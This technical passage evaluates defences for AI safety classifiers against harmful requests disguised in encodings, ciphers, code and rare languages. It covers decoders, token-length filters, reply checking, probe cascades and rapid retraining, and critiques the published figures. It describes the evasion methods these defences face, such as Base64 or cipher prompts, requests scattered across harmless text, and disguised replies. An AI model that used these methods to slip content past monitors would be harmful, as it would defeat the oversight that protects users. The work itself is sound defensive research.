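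recall after decoding ≈ share decoded correctly × recall on plain text

A decoder can raise a guard's performance on encoded requests at most to the guard's level on plain text, and it does not help with encodings it does not cover.

Decoding seems to block fewer harmless requests than fine-tuning does. *DecipherGuard* combines recall and false positives into one score, the square root of recall × (1 − false-positive rate). The published scores imply a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for Llama Guard, with or without the decoder, and about 1% after fine-tuning. But the harmless prompts were all in plain language, so these rates do not cover harmless prompts in Base64 or Zulu. The fine-tuning examples also seem to have been all harmful, so they would not have trained the guard to let harmless text in those formats through. Decoding added 37.7 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on Caesar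 shifts, to the 333 that the guard already took.

Each extra decoded version gives the guard another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and checks 26 versions of every prompt, it could flag up to 2.6% of harmless prompts. The second step therefore keeps only output that looks like language.

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) combines a Base64 decoder with a much smaller guard. A 33-million-parameter model turns each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple classifier uses them to estimate the probability of harm. The guard caught all 100 harmful Base64 prompts with the decoder and only 7 without it. It caught none of 60 prompts that placed the request in a harmless-looking structure, because their words were already readable and there was nothing to decode.

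Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught all 60 prompts with no false positives. However, they chose the lower threshold using those same 60 prompts, and their figures are inconsistent. They report that most of the prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below even the lower threshold. They also report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, yet about one in twenty prompts flagged at the 0.25 threshold was harmless. The result needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

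Their Base64 detector also shows how a decoder can affect harmless users. As published, its rule matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, which includes all ordinary letters, so taken literally, it would trigger decoding on the word "bread". The program also adds the word "DECODED" to decoded text, and the classifier could respond to that label. The test included no harmless Base64, so it cannot rule this out. The wrapper control described earlier would check for this by adding the label to harmless plain text and seeing whether the guard flags it.

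A test of a decoding step should score the formats it can decode separately from those it can't. If the step works, recall on the formats it decodes should come close to recall on plain text, and the false-positive rate on matched harmless requests should stay near its plain-text level. Recall on the other formats should not change. If it rises, something other than decoding is responsible, such as a guard that flags garbled output. The harmless set should include encoded images, access keys and multilingual text, because these will appear in the decoder's input in practice.

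For Rust or SQL, which have no decoder, a language model could describe the request contained in the code and pass the description to the guard. This requires an extra model call, and it works only if the model can read the format and describes the request accurately. The restatement check from the section on diagnosis gives a first estimate of how often this would work.

### Flagging text that splits into short tokens

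An operator can also look for encoded text without trying to read it. *Broken-Token* does this with the average number of characters per token:

characters per token = characters in the text ÷ tokens in the text

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of symbols that often occur together. Common English words become single tokens, but ciphertext rarely contains these common sequences, so it splits into short tokens. In one example from the paper, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 in a Caesar cipher (2.1 characters per token). The filter flags a text when its average number of characters per token is below a threshold, which was between 2.69 and 2.92 for the four tokenizers tested.

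The test used about 20,000 English prompts, each in plain form and in five disguises: Base64, binary code, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and letters replaced by similar-looking digits. Accuracy ranged from 99.7% to 99.9%, depending on the tokenizer. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same prompts, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. But the rule isn't specific to any of the five disguises, so it is more likely than a decoder to detect an unfamiliar cipher.

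Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how often harmless users would be blocked, because five-sixths of the test prompts were encoded. When the researchers compared the plain prompts with one disguise at a time, accuracy was identical for four of the five disguises. Most likely, nearly all the errors were the same plain prompts, wrongly flagged each time. That would put the false-positive rate on plain English between about 0.4% and 1.2%. The production system built by Cunningham and colleagues flagged only 0.05% of traffic, so blocking everything below the threshold would probably stop too many harmless prompts for a general chat service.

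The measure probably won't flag ordinary code, SQL or LaTeX, because tokenizers learn from large amounts of code and programs contain many ordinary words. The query "SELECT name FROM recipes WHERE nuts = 0;" has 40 characters, so a tokenizer that splits it into ten tokens would give it an average of 4 characters per token, well above the threshold. A LaTeX document that is mostly prose should pass too, but a dense formula might not, since it contains many single letters, braces and backslashes. In either case, the result depends on the notation, not on whether the request is harmful. The filter would also miss a cipher that hides a message in ordinary words, like the two verse ciphers in the CIFR benchmark.

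Languages outside the tokenizer's main training data are a bigger problem. *Broken-Token* reports that the measure became much worse at separating disguised text from ordinary text when the ordinary text included Chinese and Arabic. It adds a second tokenizer, from GPT-2, which often needs several tokens for one Chinese character. Decoding those tokens separately produces more characters than the original text contains, which identifies the script. The filter can then exempt such text, but it would also exempt disguised Chinese or Arabic. The fix may not help languages that use the Latin alphabet but are rare in training data. Their words could split into short tokens and look like ciphertext, and the second tokenizer would not single them out because they use ordinary letters.

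Hashes, access keys and encoded images would probably be flagged as well, because they are nearly random and contain few familiar sequences. Tables of numbers could be flagged too. The paper also describes a version that checks a few tokens at a time to find encoded passages inside ordinary text. This version would make these errors more common, since a single tracking number could cause a long message to be flagged. The paper reports no separate tests on hashes, data files or source code.

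The filter is therefore more useful for deciding which prompts need a closer look than for blocking them. The operator can send flagged text to the decoders or to a larger guard, or check the reply more strictly. A false positive then adds some computing time instead of causing a refusal. Testers of this arrangement should measure, on each held-out format, the share of prompts the filter flags, the recall of the whole system, and the share of benign twins the whole system blocks. The filter alone should flag harmful prompts and their twins about equally often, so any harm gap has to come from the next stage.

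### Checking the reply, alone or with the prompt

A guard that checks the reply may not need to read the prompt's format if the guarded model answers in plain language. This is why Llama Guard did much better on decrypted text than on ciphertext in tests by Maskey and colleagues. In principle, checking the reply works for any format that the guarded model can read, including one invented after the guard was trained.

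An output guard loses this advantage when the reply is disguised too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two cases. A reply in Base64 can be decoded without seeing the prompt, so a capable output guard might still catch it. But if the prompt tells the model to replace sensitive terms with harmless ones, the guard needs the prompt to understand the reply. Seeing the prompt should also help with invented notations, because the prompt has to contain their rules, but the guard must still be able to apply them.

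In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a single guard reads the prompt alone, then rechecks the whole exchange as the reply grows. They found that prompts that scatter a request across harmless text often became detectable once the model began to answer. Their explanation is that the reassembled pieces often resemble the ciphers that their input guards learn to block. The guard may therefore be reacting partly to how the text looks, so a test of this remedy needs benign twins as much as a test of an input guard does.

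Disguising the reply also makes the guarded model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. This limits the harm from some disguises, but the two attacks lowered the score by different amounts, so other disguises might lower it less.

Reading the whole exchange took a lot of compute at first. Later versions reduced this by using a low-compute check to decide which exchanges needed a more intensive one. The table lists compute relative to the older system.

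| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the last system, a linear probe reads the guarded model's activations throughout the reply and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate guard. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the guard's scores. None of the newer systems refused more production traffic than the older one, but the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate guards did.

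The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the testers' questions and rewards changed. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although the programme's participants had found none. The counts are evidence that reading the exchange helps against determined people, but they cover attacks of all kinds and so don't measure recall on unseen formats.

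For that, the tester should send held-out requests to the guarded model and score plain and disguised replies separately. If a share *p* of harmful replies is in plain language,

recall on harmful replies = *p* × recall on plain replies + (1 − *p*) × recall on disguised replies

Suppose 80% of replies are plain, and the guard catches 95% of those but only 5% of disguised ones. Its overall recall is 77%. But anyone trying to evade it can ask for a disguised reply every time, so the 5% matters more. The tester should repeat the test with benign twins and record how far each reply had got when the guard stopped it. Stopping late may let harmful text through, and a false alarm halfway through an answer annoys a harmless user.

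### Adding a format after its first sighting

No operator can anticipate every notation, so some will appear in real traffic first. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed retraining the guard on variants of the first examples found. Their most effective version has four steps:

1. Collect at least one successful attack of each kind.
2. Have a language model write about 1,000 variants of each, using the same strategy for other harmful requests.
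3. Fine-tune the guard on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. Reset the threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

After Llama Guard 2 was trained on one example of each of six attack strategies, along with generated variants, attacks of the same kind succeeded 99.6% less often, and unseen variants 93.6% less often. The average attack success rate was about 1.3% with the full set of generated variants, but 12% when the training set contained only the observed attacks, repeated to fill it.

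One of the six strategies comes close to testing format transfer, because the researchers adapted the guard to requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes and then tested it on Morse code. The 93.6% is an average over all six tests, three of which changed the notation in some way, so it does not show how well the guard did on Morse. The harmless examples came from WildChat, so the guard could have learned that encoded text is harmful, as the CIFR probe might have. This would lower the success rate of Morse attacks even if the guard could not read Morse. Refusals on WildChat rose only slightly, but few of those conversations are likely to contain Morse.

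The generated variants also need checking. Peng and colleagues found that many, including a cipher prompt, did not faithfully reproduce the original attack. For encodings and ciphers, it is safer to convert labelled requests and their benign twins with a program, as when building the test set.

Retraining can be quick. The fine-tuning for *DecipherGuard* took 58 minutes on two graphics cards. Noticing the new format is harder, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate it. Their guard is a 137-million-parameter model that measures how far each prompt lies from the safe and unsafe prompts in its training data. If *f* is the guard's internal representation of the prompt, *μ* the average representation of one class, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the representations vary, the distance is

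*d* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

When the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and uses it to update a small part of the guard.

This method identified new attacks with 95.5% recall and 96.8% precision. The guard then needed a median of two updates, and at most 38, to reach its best performance on a new attack. After all the updates, its F1 on familiar prompts was 85%, so it had kept its earlier abilities. But Yang and colleagues had trained the guard with jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar text, which may have made the later attacks easier to identify.

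A harmless request would also trigger the same alarm if it were the first in a new notation. An operator who labelled every such prompt "unsafe" would be training the guard to detect unfamiliar formats rather than harm, so someone has to read a sample and label it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guard that updates itself from production traffic, points out that ordinary-looking harmful text may never trigger the alarm. A harmful request in readable Python could easily be such a case. The same paper notes that methods which store past attacks need to see an attack first and generalise weakly to its variants.

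Waiting until a new format is first seen is reasonable when a single miss does little damage. Peng and colleagues say this approach may be inadequate when one harmful reply could do substantial damage. Operators facing that risk need a check that already covers unknown formats, such as a guard that reads the whole exchange.

A tester can simulate the discovery of a new format by keeping a family of formats out of training and then treating one of them as newly found. The developer retrains the guard with 1, 5 and 25 examples of that format. After each round, the tester measures recall on new requests in that format, in another format from the same family and in an unrelated family. Matched benign requests in all three show whether the guard is simply flagging more requests, harmful or not. The tester should also retest the old formats, because an update that improves recall on one format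 can weaken the guard on another.

### Which remedy to try first

The operator can usually choose a first remedy from the diagnosis, and each remedy should change the results in a specific way. One guard can fail on different formats for different reasons, so the operator may need several remedies.

| Diagnosis | Remedy to try first | Result that would show it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the guard nor the guarded model can read the format | None yet | Not applicable; repeat the reading check whenever the guarded model changes |
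| The guard cannot read a standard encoding | Decode before classifying | Recall close to the plain-text level, with few benign twins or ordinary encoded files blocked |
| The guard cannot read a cipher or notation that has no decoder | Check the reply together with the prompt | High recall on plain and disguised replies, scored separately, with few benign twins blocked |
| The guard cannot read a format that a larger model can | Use a larger guard or a probe on the guarded model | A larger harm gap on that format at the same false-positive rate on plain text |
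| The guard reads the request but answers "safe" | Add harmful and harmless examples in several formats | Higher recall on new requests in formats still held out, with no rise in blocked twins |
| The guard reacts to the format or wrapper | Add harmless examples in that format | Fewer benign twins blocked, with recall unchanged in formats the guard can read |
| A new format appears in real traffic | Convert labelled requests and their twins, then retrain | Higher recall on new requests in that format, with no loss on older ones |
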